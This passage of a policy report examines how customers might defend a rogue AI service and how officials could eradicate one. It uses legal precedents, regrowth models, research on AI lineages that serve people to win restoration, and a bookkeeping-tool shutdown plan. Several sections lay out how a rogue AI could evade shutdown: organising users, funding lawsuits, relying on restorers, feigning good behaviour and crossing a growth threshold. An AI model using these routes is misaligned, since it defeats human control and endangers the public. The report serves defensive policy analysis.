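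| What the state gave up | The cap, until 2018 | Enforcement, until a sale | The block, until the later restrictions | The ban | The sanctions |

These five cases differ too much to show how much each condition contributes, but they do show that the number of users is a poor predictor of whether a government backs down. TikTok's 170 million American users could not stop a bill, while six Tornado Cash users won because they had good lawyers and the law did not fit the technology.

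Close substitutes also mattered less than the earlier theory suggested. Uber's customers could take taxis and TikTok's users could watch videos elsewhere, but many complained anyway, probably because the apps had made complaining so easy. Substitutes probably mattered more in Nepal, where protest was dangerous and the government had closed most of the alternatives.

An ally in power seems more valuable than a large campaign. Trump did more for TikTok with one executive order than its users did by calling Congress. Such an ally can take office years after the original decision, as Trump did before he pardoned Ross Ulbricht.

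Visible harm did not decide the Tornado Cash case because the judges only had to interpret a law. Such harm probably matters more to elected officials. New York's city council, for example, capped the number of ride-hailing cars once the harm to taxi drivers had become hard to ignore.

A wider grievance can bring in people who have little stake in the service. Anger about corruption did this in Nepal, just as anger about surveillance had helped the Swedish Pirate Party. But the movement's members may soon stop caring about the service, and restoring access may not satisfy them.

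In all five cases, the service also survived long enough for the government's reversal to matter. Uber never stopped operating, Russians could still use Telegram, and TikTok and Nepal's platforms came back quickly. The Tornado Cash pools kept working throughout the sanctions. If officials had already deleted every copy of a rogue AI, its users would gain little from a later reversal.

### Which conditions could a rogue AI meet?

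A rogue AI that could contact its users could easily organise them. It could also find good plaintiffs for a lawsuit and offer to pay their lawyers, though a lawyer who knew where the money came from might refuse it. Companies that had built products on its tools could be its wealthy backers, if they could campaign as openly as Coinbase did.

A government's own dependence on a service could also help make it back down. Russian officials kept using Telegram after their government banned it. If a customs office relied on the rogue translator from the earlier example, the minister in charge of the office might quietly ask for more time.

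The translator's service would be harder to keep legal. Once officials knew the translator was a rogue AI, they could ban payments to it, as the Treasury did with Tornado Cash in a single day. Customers could challenge the ban in court, but they might have to stop using the service while awaiting a ruling.

A rogue AI might find an ally in government, though probably not a reliable one. Politicians could defend TikTok by promising to put it under American ownership, but a politician who defended a rogue AI would have to explain why nobody needed to control it, and would share the blame for whatever it did next. A foreign government that benefited from the service and expected others to bear most of the risk might find the AI easier to defend.

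The rogue translator's hardest problem would be that it has no owner to make a deal. Uber gave New York its trip data, ByteDance gave up most of TikTok's US business, and Durov offered to cooperate with the Russian authorities. Each concession let officials retreat while claiming to have gained something. Nobody could make such an offer for Tornado Cash's pools, and its users had to defeat the government outright in court. The translator could promise to limit its activities, but no owner would be answerable if it broke the promise, and officials would have to check every copy.

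## How could defenders make eradication slower or costlier?

Users can prolong the removal of a rogue AI service even if the government doesn't back down. Copies that officials miss may multiply while the search goes on, so supporters help the service by hiding copies, starting new ones or making officials pause.

### How thorough does each sweep have to be?

Suppose officials remove copies in repeated sweeps. Each sweep removes a share *k* of the copies, and before the next one the survivors grow by a factor of 1 + *g*. If *g* is 0.5, for example, 100 survivors become 150. After one sweep and the regrowth that follows, *N* copies have become:

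N × (1 − k) × (1 + g)

The number of copies falls only if *k* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). At *g* = 0.5, officials must remove more than 33% of the copies each time. If money, hosting or fresh copies from people who help raise *g* to 1.5, officials must remove more than 60%. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Share removed in each sweep | Regrowth (*g*) | Copies after ten sweeps |
|---|---|---|
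| 50% | 0.5 | About 56 |
| 50% | 1.5 | About 9,300 |
| 80% | 0.5 | None; fewer than one remains after six sweeps |
| 80% | 1.5 | About one |

ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, applies the same rule to grey squirrels, an American species that is replacing the native red squirrel in parts of Italy. The population will decline only if trappers remove far more animals than the females can replace.

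The formula treats every copy as equally easy to find. In practice officials would probably find the easy ones first, so *k* would fall as the effort went on.

### Five routes, and how few people each needs

| Route | Fewest people needed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Court challenge | One claimant with a lawyer and the right to sue | Sweeps stop while judges decide |
| Political pressure | One well-placed ally, or thousands of ordinary users | Officials postpone or narrow the removal |
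| Refusal to cooperate or report | One person who controls a machine with a copy on it | Officials find fewer copies |
| Restoration | One person with a copy and the means to run it | The number of copies grows faster |
| Demand for a successor | Enough customers to pay for one server | A new agent replaces the old one |

A court challenge can defeat an eradication effort even if the challengers lose. In May 1997 Italy's National Wildlife Institute began a trial eradication of grey squirrels in a park at Racconigi, near Turin (Bertolino, 2003, *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy*). According to ISPRA, two trappers removed 188 of an estimated 300 to 350 squirrels in eight days. In June three animal rights groups took the institute to court, and the work stopped. The case ended with the institute's acquittal in July 2000, but by then the squirrels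 had spread and experts no longer considered eradication feasible.

The squirrels' defenders needed only a suspension, while Tornado Cash's users had to win their case. A rogue AI's customers would therefore have a much better chance of delaying its removal in court if officials had to stop their sweeps during the case.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, takes the stricter approach. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability in an emergency. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company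 could later go to a federal appeals court.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would do little about an agent without an owner, since it covers only systems whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Officials would have to use other powers against a rogue agent, and those might allow a judge to halt the eradication.

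Political pressure usually needs more people than a lawsuit, but one ally in the right position can be enough. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that in September 2026 the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate normally fast-tracks bills by unanimous consent, which one senator can refuse.

Pressure can also slow a removal that goes ahead. When Italy tried again to control its grey squirrels, animal rights activists and some local communities delayed the work in two regions, according to Regions4's *EC-SQUARE* (2019). In a city park in Genoa, the project sterilised squirrels instead of killing them. According to ISPRA, four people took 60 days to deal with 188 animals there, while two people took eight days to deal with the same number at Racconigi. If everyone worked every day, Genoa took 15 times as much labour. The sites also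 differed, so the gentler method may not explain the whole gap. Officials who promised to recover every customer's files before wiping a rogue AI's servers might similarly win public support but slow their sweeps.

People may refuse to cooperate or report simply because they fear confiscation or prosecution. Suppose 100 people each control a machine with a copy on it, and each has a 99% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 report theirs is only about 37%. Officials could remove almost every copy and still leave one that spreads again.

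In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes a similar difficulty. If an AI spread as a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, someone would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device".

Customers can attract a successor without intending to help anybody, as darknet buyers did. Suppose a rogue translator costs $2,000 a month to run and each customer pays $5 a month. A replacement would cover its costs with 400 customers, or one in 250 of the 100,000 in the earlier example. Even if officials had removed every copy of the first agent by then, they would have to start again with the second.

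### Why a few restorers may outweigh many petitioners

In the table above, officials who remove 80% of the copies in each sweep finish in six sweeps if *g* is 0.5. But if one supporter has a stored copy and restarts it after every sweep, the officials never finish. More thorough sweeps do not help, because the supporter can start another copy even after officials have removed all the others.

Several restorers can keep a larger population going. If they start *R* new copies after each sweep, the number of copies just before the next sweep settles at:

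R / [1 − (1 − k)(1 + g)]

If restorers add ten new copies each time and *g* is 0.5, this comes to 40 copies when officials remove half in each sweep, and about 14 when they remove 80%. To get to zero, officials would have to find the restorers or their stored copies.

Petitioners, like those who tried to save GPT-4o, don't change *k* or *g* unless somebody in charge listens to them. A large campaign could still help a rogue agent indirectly, by getting sweeps suspended or by making potential restorers feel justified in helping.

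The comparison has a limit. A restored copy on one slow machine might serve only a few people and do little damage, so officials may be able to tolerate it for a while. They could also arrest whoever restored it, whereas arresting petitioners would be unlawful in many countries and would probably lead more people to petition. But tolerating the copy would be risky if it could spread again.

### Would people restore the AIs that served them?

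A restorer has to choose which AI to help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what could happen if people favour the systems that have served them.

Their model groups AI copies into lineages, whose members inherit the same pattern of behaviour. In each generation, a cycle of training and deployment, a copy either provides a service to people or spends all its resources on replicating. A copy that provides a service has fewer resources left for replicating. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in shared software or a coordinated shutdown, hits every copy in a lineage, and the copies must be restored before they can continue.

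Serving people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but helps it recover after a shock, because people are more likely to restore copies that served them. Over many generations, a lineage that mixes service with replication can outgrow one that only replicates.

Lo and Zhao calculate the best mix for the case without rewards, in which people restore AIs after shocks but give them nothing extra in normal times:

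f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

- *f* is the share of a lineage's copies that serve people when the lineage grows as fast as possible in the long run. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.
- *p* is the chance of a shock in one generation.
- *c* is the fraction of a copy's resources that service uses up.
- *s* is the chance that people restore a copy that served them. They restore a copy that did not with a chance of 1 − *s*. The formula applies when *s* is above one half.
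- *r* is the difference between those two chances, or 2*s* − 1.
- *h_A* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself after a shock, measured in new copies for each existing copy.
- *h_H* is the human capacity to restore it, measured in the same way for each copy that people choose to help.

The first part of the formula is the value of service as insurance. The second part reduces that value because some human help goes to AIs that did not serve anyone. The third part reduces it further because a lineage that can restore itself needs people less.

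Suppose a shock has a 10% chance of occurring in each generation (*p* = 0.1), service uses 20% of a copy's resources (*c* = 0.2), and people restore 90% of the copies that served them (*s* = 0.9). Then *r* is 0.8. If the lineage cannot restore itself at all, the share of its copies that serve people is 0.5 − 0.1125, or about 0.39. If its capacity to restore itself is 0.2 of human capacity, the share drops to 0.16. At about 0.34 or above, no copies serve people.

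The ratio can rise even if the AI gets no better at restoring itself. Lo and Zhao point out that a fixed amount of human help is divided among more copies as the population grows. In the example, if a lineage starts at a ratio of 0.2 and its population doubles, each copy can expect half as much human help, so the ratio rises to 0.4 and service disappears.

In one version of the model, the lineage can also spend resources on restoring itself. It abruptly stops providing service once self-repair produces more recovery than service does for the same resources. This suggests that a rogue AI that treated its customers well while it depended on them might stop doing so once it had better ways to survive, but that is an inference, because the model doesn't include customers or escaped agents.

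Human helpers also face something close to Olson's free-rider problem. Checking which AIs have served people takes effort, but everyone may share in the benefits. If the benefits are fully shared, people who check do worse in the model than those who don't, and eventually nobody checks. By extension, a rogue AI's customers might each want it restored but hope that somebody else will take the legal risk.

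#### What the model leaves out

An AI that serves people can still be dangerous. Lo and Zhao call a copy "aligned" when it serves people and replicates less as a result, whatever its aims. An agent that translated labels cheaply to gain protectors, and planned to harm them later, would count as aligned for as long as it kept translating. Another part of the paper covers AIs that pretend to behave well to pass human evaluation, but it doesn't include shocks or restoration, so it doesn't show whether deceptive generosity would win an AI more restorers.

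The model also leaves out politics. The people in it do not vote, sue or lobby, and no government tries to stop them from restoring an AI. Lo and Zhao treat the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, partly because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

We also infer that repeated, incomplete sweeps could favour rogue agents with loyal customers. If we count each sweep as a shock and sweeps double *p* from 0.1 to 0.2, the formula's best share of service rises from 0.39 to 0.90 for a lineage that can't restore itself. But this effect may be much too slow to matter during an eradication campaign. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of AIs after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach its best mix, and each generation lasts between a few months and a year. An agent that could plan ahead might court customers much sooner,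 but the model does not include planning.

### What a delay could cost

A pause in removal delays eradication by more than the length of the pause. Suppose officials remove half the copies in each sweep, *g* is 0.5, and a lawsuit makes them miss four sweeps. The number of copies grows about fivefold. When officials start again, they need about six sweeps to get back to where they were. If they removed 80% each time, they would need only two, so the same lawsuit could delay a thorough operation less than a weak one.

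This calculation assumes that the agent grows at the same rate however many copies exist. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that become more capable as a group. Their agents gain members by breaking into computers or otherwise acquiring resources, and they pool what they learn. In each round the group changes in size by about:

N × [κ × P(N) − μ]

A group of *N* active agents jointly tries to add members and succeeds with probability *P(N)*. A success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. In each round, the group loses a share *μ* of its agents, for example because somebody detects them or they run out of money. The group grows only if *P(N)* is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

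Larger groups are more likely to succeed because they can search for opportunities in more places at once. In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. These small gains add up, and a group of more than about 463 agents grows even if no individual agent improves.

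Biologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and a colleague found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

A delay could let an agent population cross such a threshold. Suppose a group of 200 agents is slowly shrinking under the conditions in the example. Official removals cause half of its losses, and a court suspends those removals. The necessary success rate falls from 20% to 10%, which lowers the threshold from 463 agents to 16, and the group begins to grow. If each success doubles the group, it passes 463 after about ten rounds. If officials then resumed removals at the old rate, the group would keep growing.

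Crawley and Tanaka do not discuss court orders, so this example is an inference from their equations. They also leave out human supporters, but the same reasoning suggests that a few could matter when a group is near the threshold. Supporters who started another 70 agents would take a declining group of 400 over the threshold, but would make little difference to a group of 50.

Nobody knows whether a real threshold lies near 463 agents or exists at all. Crawley and Tanaka offer their model as a toy theory and do not claim that current agents are close to takeoff. OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of up to 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computers never run short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If officials noticed larger groups sooner, a group's losses would rise as it grew, and the threshold could be much higher.

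### The cost of stopping lawful services

Officials who fear delay may prefer to shut down a lot of computing power at once. Papernot warns that this will become harder as companies and public institutions build AI into their work, because a shutdown will also stop their lawful services. He expects the costs to be "enormous". As with Russia's 2018 block on Telegram, the people complaining would only want their own services back, and they could far outnumber the rogue agent's customers.

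A US order against Anthropic in 2026 had this kind of side effect, though it concerned lawful products. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that the government told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its American users, so it disabled access for everyone.

Small companies may suffer most from a shutdown. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can usually afford to use a wider range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. A small payroll company that had never dealt with a rogue agent might therefore press officials to restore its computing service as urgently as the agent's customers would.

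A narrower shutdown would provoke less opposition but might be slower. Suppose a broad shutdown removes 80% of the copies in each sweep, a narrow one removes 40%, and the remaining copies grow by half between sweeps (*g* = 0.5). Starting from 1,000 copies, the broad shutdown takes six sweeps to get below one copy, and the narrow one takes 66. If human help raised *g* above about 0.67, the narrow shutdown would not reduce the number of copies.

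## What would keep users from becoming defenders?

Officials might remove most of the support for a rogue AI service just by telling customers what it is. A shopkeeper who learns that nobody controls her AI translator has new reasons to stop using it: it could misuse her customers' details, nobody would answer for its mistakes, and paying it might be a crime. If most people reacted like this, officials could close a service with millions of users and few people would defend it.

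### Would customers leave once they knew?

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues tested the milder surprise of learning that a caller is a chatbot. They worked with a financial company that telephoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, using chatbots for some calls and people for the rest. Chatbots that did not say they were chatbots sold as much as skilled salespeople did. When a chatbot said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers thought it less knowledgeable and less caring, although its competence had not changed.

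A rogue AI that had to identify itself might therefore struggle to win new customers. The experiment is weaker evidence about existing customers, who would already know whether the service worked. Customers with experience of AI also reacted less strongly in 2019, and people have become more used to it since. On the other hand, the chatbot belonged to a company that could control it, and learning that nobody controls an AI is more alarming than learning that it is a chatbot.

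People can also disapprove of a service and keep using it. In March 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 26% of Facebook's adult American users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year. Yet Facebook reported about 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada throughout 2018. Users still had friends on Facebook, and no other site could easily replace it. A firm that kept all its accounts in a rogue AI's software might be just as reluctant to move.

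Suppose 95% of a rogue service's 2 million customers left when they learned what it was. The remaining 100,000 would be a much smaller constituency, but they would all want the service despite knowing what it was. Anyone willing to hide or restart a copy would probably be among them.

### Alarm after the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion in July brought new members to groups that oppose advanced AI, and so did the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. After the intrusion, about 100 people a week signed up to volunteer with PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, twice as many as before. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 signed up, according to a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva republished and Srednja.hr summarised.

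Volunteer sign-ups do not measure public opinion. The 681 people chose to join a campaign, and some may have been attracted by the protests PauseAI organised in Paris, London and Berlin that week. The movement also includes people with different complaints. A PauseAI organiser handing out leaflets in London met people worried about schoolchildren's thinking skills and sloppy office work, as well as some who feared extinction.

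Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in NBC's midterm exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the finding combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity bills. It also does not show whether those voters would give up an AI service they used themselves.

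Voters can fear AI in general and still value a particular product, and at least one politician seems to expect them to defend it. When Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligent AI, he promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

The new campaigners could still make removal easier by speaking for the larger public at risk, which otherwise has trouble organising. But Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, expects disruptive protests to turn people against the movement. A customer who saw campaigners as extremists might be more willing to defend the service they opposed.

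### Acting before people depend on it

A service that opened last week has few loyal customers and no businesses built on its tools. Officials who close it this early will meet less resistance, but they will also have less evidence that it is dangerous or that nobody controls it. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): people can change a technology most easily before they know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become difficult.

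Waiting for stronger proof that a service is rogue may not be worthwhile, because its customer base can grow faster than the chance of a mistake falls. Suppose a suspicious service has 1,000 customers and doubles in size every month, and that closing it by mistake would cost each customer $500. If officials act when they are 60% sure that it is rogue, the expected cost of a mistake is 40% of $500,000, or $200,000. If they wait five months and become 95% sure, the service will have 32,000 customers, and the expected cost will be 5% of $16 million, or $800,000.

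That calculation covers only one service. Officials who closed every service at 60% certainty would be wrong four times in ten, and the owners of the lawful businesses they had closed would sue. A successful challenge could also make officials hesitate to act again, as happened after Colombia first tried to close DMG.

A less drastic early step would be to stop the service from taking new customers while investigators find out who runs it. Existing customers would keep their access for now, and fewer people would come to depend on the service. But a capable agent would notice and could start moving its money or copying itself.

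Better records of who built an agent would give officials stronger proof sooner. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September. The bill would ask the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for organisations on tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. A payroll company that followed them might discover that a supplier had no owner before building a product on that supplier's software.

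### Giving customers somewhere lawful to go

In December 2007 NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store, so viewers lost a lawful way to buy them. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Brett Danaher, Samita Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compares piracy of NBC's programmes with piracy of other networks' programmes before and after the removal. It estimates that the removal raised piracy of NBC's programmes by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day, roughly twice the number iTunes had been selling.

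After NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy fell by less than it had risen when the network left, and the fall could have been due to chance. People who had learned to download programmes for free may have seen little reason to pay again. If so, officials should have a lawful substitute ready before they close a rogue service, because customers who find an illegal one in the meantime may stay with it.

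The substitute can cost more than the rogue service, as long as the difference is too small to make finding another illegal supplier worth the trouble. That depends partly on how many illegal suppliers remain. Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied this in Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. The results below come from their *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2015) and *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), which compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

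| Date of the blocks | Sites blocked | Effect on piracy | Effect on lawful viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Pirate Bay | Little overall change, as users found other sites or ways around the block | No increase |
| October and November 2013 | 19 | A clear fall | Visits to paid streaming sites up 12% among users of the blocked sites |
| November 2014 | 53 | Down 22% among users of the blocked sites | Visits to paid streaming sites up 6%; viewing on free, advertising-funded sites up 10% |

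In 2013, the heaviest users of the blocked sites increased their visits to paid services by 23.6%, and the lightest users by 3.5%. This pattern makes it more likely that the blocks caused the increase. Even in 2014, most of the affected users' piracy continued, although visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90%.

Operation Onymous left two large drug markets open, and buyers had no legal supplier. Sales soon recovered. Conditions were more favorable for the British blocks on piracy sites, which covered many of the popular sites while Netflix and similar services were expanding. Closing many outlets therefore seems most useful where officials can reach nearly all of them and customers can buy something similar legally.

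If investigators wait to close many outlets together, the ones they have already found could keep spreading. After finding one rogue bookkeeping service, they might need weeks to find nine others. They would also be more likely to include a lawful service by mistake. Substitutes are easier to provide for some services than for others. A government could subsidise cheap translation, but it could not easily supply another copy of somebody's AI companion.

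### Notice, data and time to move

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o in 2026, and gave business customers longer. Notice may make people feel less coerced, which could matter if coercion leads them to demand rights, as the posts about GPT-4o's first removal tentatively suggest. But OpenAI controlled the model. If officials warned a rogue agent's customers, they would also be warning an agent they don't control.

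Officials can avoid this problem by stopping the agent immediately and keeping only what its customers need. The FBI did something similar in November 2011, when it broke up a criminal group whose malicious program, DNSChanger, had infected about 4 million computers. The program made each computer look up website addresses on the criminals' servers. If the FBI had switched those servers off, many victims would have lost access to the web without knowing why.

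A US court instead allowed the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit, to run legitimate replacement servers. The criminals lost control at once, but their victims had until March 2012 to repair their computers, a deadline the court later extended to July. More than 200,000 computers were still infected when the replacement servers closed, but that was a small fraction of the original number, and internet providers helped some of the remaining victims.

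DNSChanger's victims had not chosen the service, and the replacement only had to look up addresses. Replacing a rogue AI that answers legal questions or writes software would be much harder. For a simpler service, officials might need to preserve only the records. They could openly run an ordinary program that lets customers read and download their files. Dutch police similarly kept the Hansa market running after they took control of it, though they did so secretly and let the illegal trade continue.

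Returning data also takes work that officials have sometimes neglected. Kyle Goodwin still did not have his videos five years after the Megaupload seizure. Before returning files that users had stored with a rogue AI, officials would have to check that the files did not contain a hidden copy of the agent. Deadlines can also slip, as one did with DNSChanger, and each extension would be risky if the transition depended on keeping part of the agent running.

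### Showing people the evidence

Customers are more likely to accept a service's closure if they can see why it happened, and the most persuasive evidence would probably concern them directly. A bookkeeper may be unmoved by a general warning about uncontrolled AI, but she will want to know if her software copied her clients' bank details to an unidentified server.

Evidence of harm does not always turn people against a service. MMM's investors turned on Mavrodi only when they saw for themselves that he would not pay. If customers already distrust officials, an official announcement may have little effect until an accountant, a trade association or another customer confirms it.

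Sometimes officials cannot publish the evidence because it might reveal how they found the agent or describe a security flaw that other agents could exploit. American lawmakers received secret briefings about TikTok, but its users had to rely largely on officials' descriptions of the threat. The Supreme Court later upheld the TikTok law and said it had relied on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

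Officials could let independent experts inspect the secret evidence and publish a conclusion. This would help only if people trusted the experts, and choosing and briefing them could take weeks. A government could reasonably close the service before the experts report, as long as it preserved enough evidence for them to check.

### Does punishing users work?

The American record industry tried to frighten file-sharers by suing them. In September 2003 its trade association, the RIAA, filed its first 261 lawsuits against people it accused of sharing songs. By December 2008, when it announced an end to mass lawsuits, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people.

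At first, the threat seemed to work. In Pew surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. By February 2004 it had risen to 18%, although some of those people were using new lawful services. Some respondents may also have kept downloading but stopped admitting it.

Records of what people actually shared are less encouraging. In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Sudip Bhattacharjee, Ram Gopal and colleagues followed more than 2,000 file-sharers. Many began offering fewer songs, but plenty of music remained available. BigChampagne, a company that measured activity on file-sharing networks, estimated that the number of Americans using them at any one time roughly doubled between 2003 and 2005.

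The risk to each person was small. If about 20 million Americans shared music during those five years, the 35,000 cases reached about one in 570 of them. Most of those who faced legal action settled, typically for $3,000 to $5,000. At $4,000 a case, the expected legal cost of five years of free music was about $7 per person.

Few of the people sued led a movement. The lawsuits divided users because each defendant could end her own case by settling for a few thousand dollars instead of risking far more in court, and most did. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who fought her case, ended up with a $222,000 judgment against her for sharing 24 songs.

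The lawsuits damaged the industry's reputation. One of the first 261 cases involved a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother settled for $2,000, and it gave the industry's opponents a sympathetic example. Norm Coleman, a Republican senator, held a hearing that month on whether the industry was going too far. File-sharers did not get a change in copyright law.

Fear of liability would probably keep many customers of a rogue AI from defending it in public, but it could also stop them from reporting a saved copy. Officials would do better to promise that nobody will be prosecuted for having used the service innocently, and to give people who hold copies a short period to surrender them without penalty. Some people who knowingly helped the agent would escape punishment, but prosecutors could still pursue anyone who kept a copy running after the period ended.

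### Do the kill-switch bills help people who depend on an AI?

Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would apply to large companies rather than to an agent without an owner, but it shows what lawmakers have considered so far. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mentions users in a few places:

- A company that received an emergency order would have to tell users about it, and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". The notice would come with the order, so users might have no time to prepare.
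- Officials writing the rules would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. They could decide against it.
- They would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, a term that would probably not cover a small shop's accounts.
- Only the company could use the bill's appeal process. The bill provides no compensation for its customers and does not require anybody to return their data.

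The company would have to preserve the AI's weights, so officials could restore the system if the order proved mistaken, but its users could also campaign over the surviving copy. Nonpublic information that the company gave the government would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so users who doubted the official explanation might have trouble checking it. The department would, however, have to report its reasons to Congress.

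More broadly, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects such a law to create a false baseline of safety that companies would meet without trying to exceed, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Unless the rules require plans to help customers through a shutdown, companies are likely to leave them out. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that when a business buys software with AI built into it, either the seller or the buyer might claim the right to decide on a shutdown.

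The bill is still in committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because his party won control of both chambers in November and he will join its House leadership in January.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the related AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul objected and blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill in September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate could still consider the bill through its regular process.

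Kennedy described the bill's kill switch but not what would happen to customers after someone used it. Paul came closer to that question when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He was objecting to the burden of the requirement, but a doctor who relied on that software would also need to know what to do when somebody used the switch.

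### A rogue bookkeeping tool with 50,000 customers

Suppose 50,000 small firms pay $20 a month for a tool that keeps their accounts and prepares their tax returns. About 10,000 also use it to pay their staff. Investigators discover that a rogue AI agent runs the tool and has been copying itself to new servers with the income. The cheapest lawful competitor costs $60 a month. Officials could proceed in this order:

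1. On the first day, hosting companies and payment firms cut off every known copy of the agent at the same time, without warning. Investigators move the firms' records to clean servers, where customers can read them but the agent cannot run. The government tells customers what happened, postpones their tax deadlines and promises not to prosecute anyone for having used the tool innocently. Banks offer to repeat the last payroll for firms that must pay wages that week. A few workers will get the wrong amount, and their employers can correct it later.

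2. In the first week, officials return the records in a format that lawful bookkeeping programs can open, starting with the firms that have staff to pay. They offer each firm a $40 monthly voucher for three months, enough to cover the difference in price. If every firm accepts, this costs $6 million. They publish the evidence that they can safely release and ask independent experts to review the rest. Anyone who has saved a copy of the agent gets 14 days to surrender it without penalty.

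3. In the first month, officials telephone the firms that have not moved. If 90% have switched, 5,000 remain, and some will need the old records for longer. Investigators watch for new bookkeeping services that suddenly attract the tool's former customers, and prosecutors begin cases against people who kept copies running after the 14 days. If one firm in 10,000 saved a working copy and did not surrender it, there are five copies still to find.

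The plan depends on a lawful competitor that can take on tens of thousands of customers in a few weeks. It also requires investigators to find most of the copies before the first day, while the agent is still earning money. If investigators learned that the agent was about to attack a payment system, they would have to cut it off before the vouchers and the clean servers were ready, and many firms would miss a payday.
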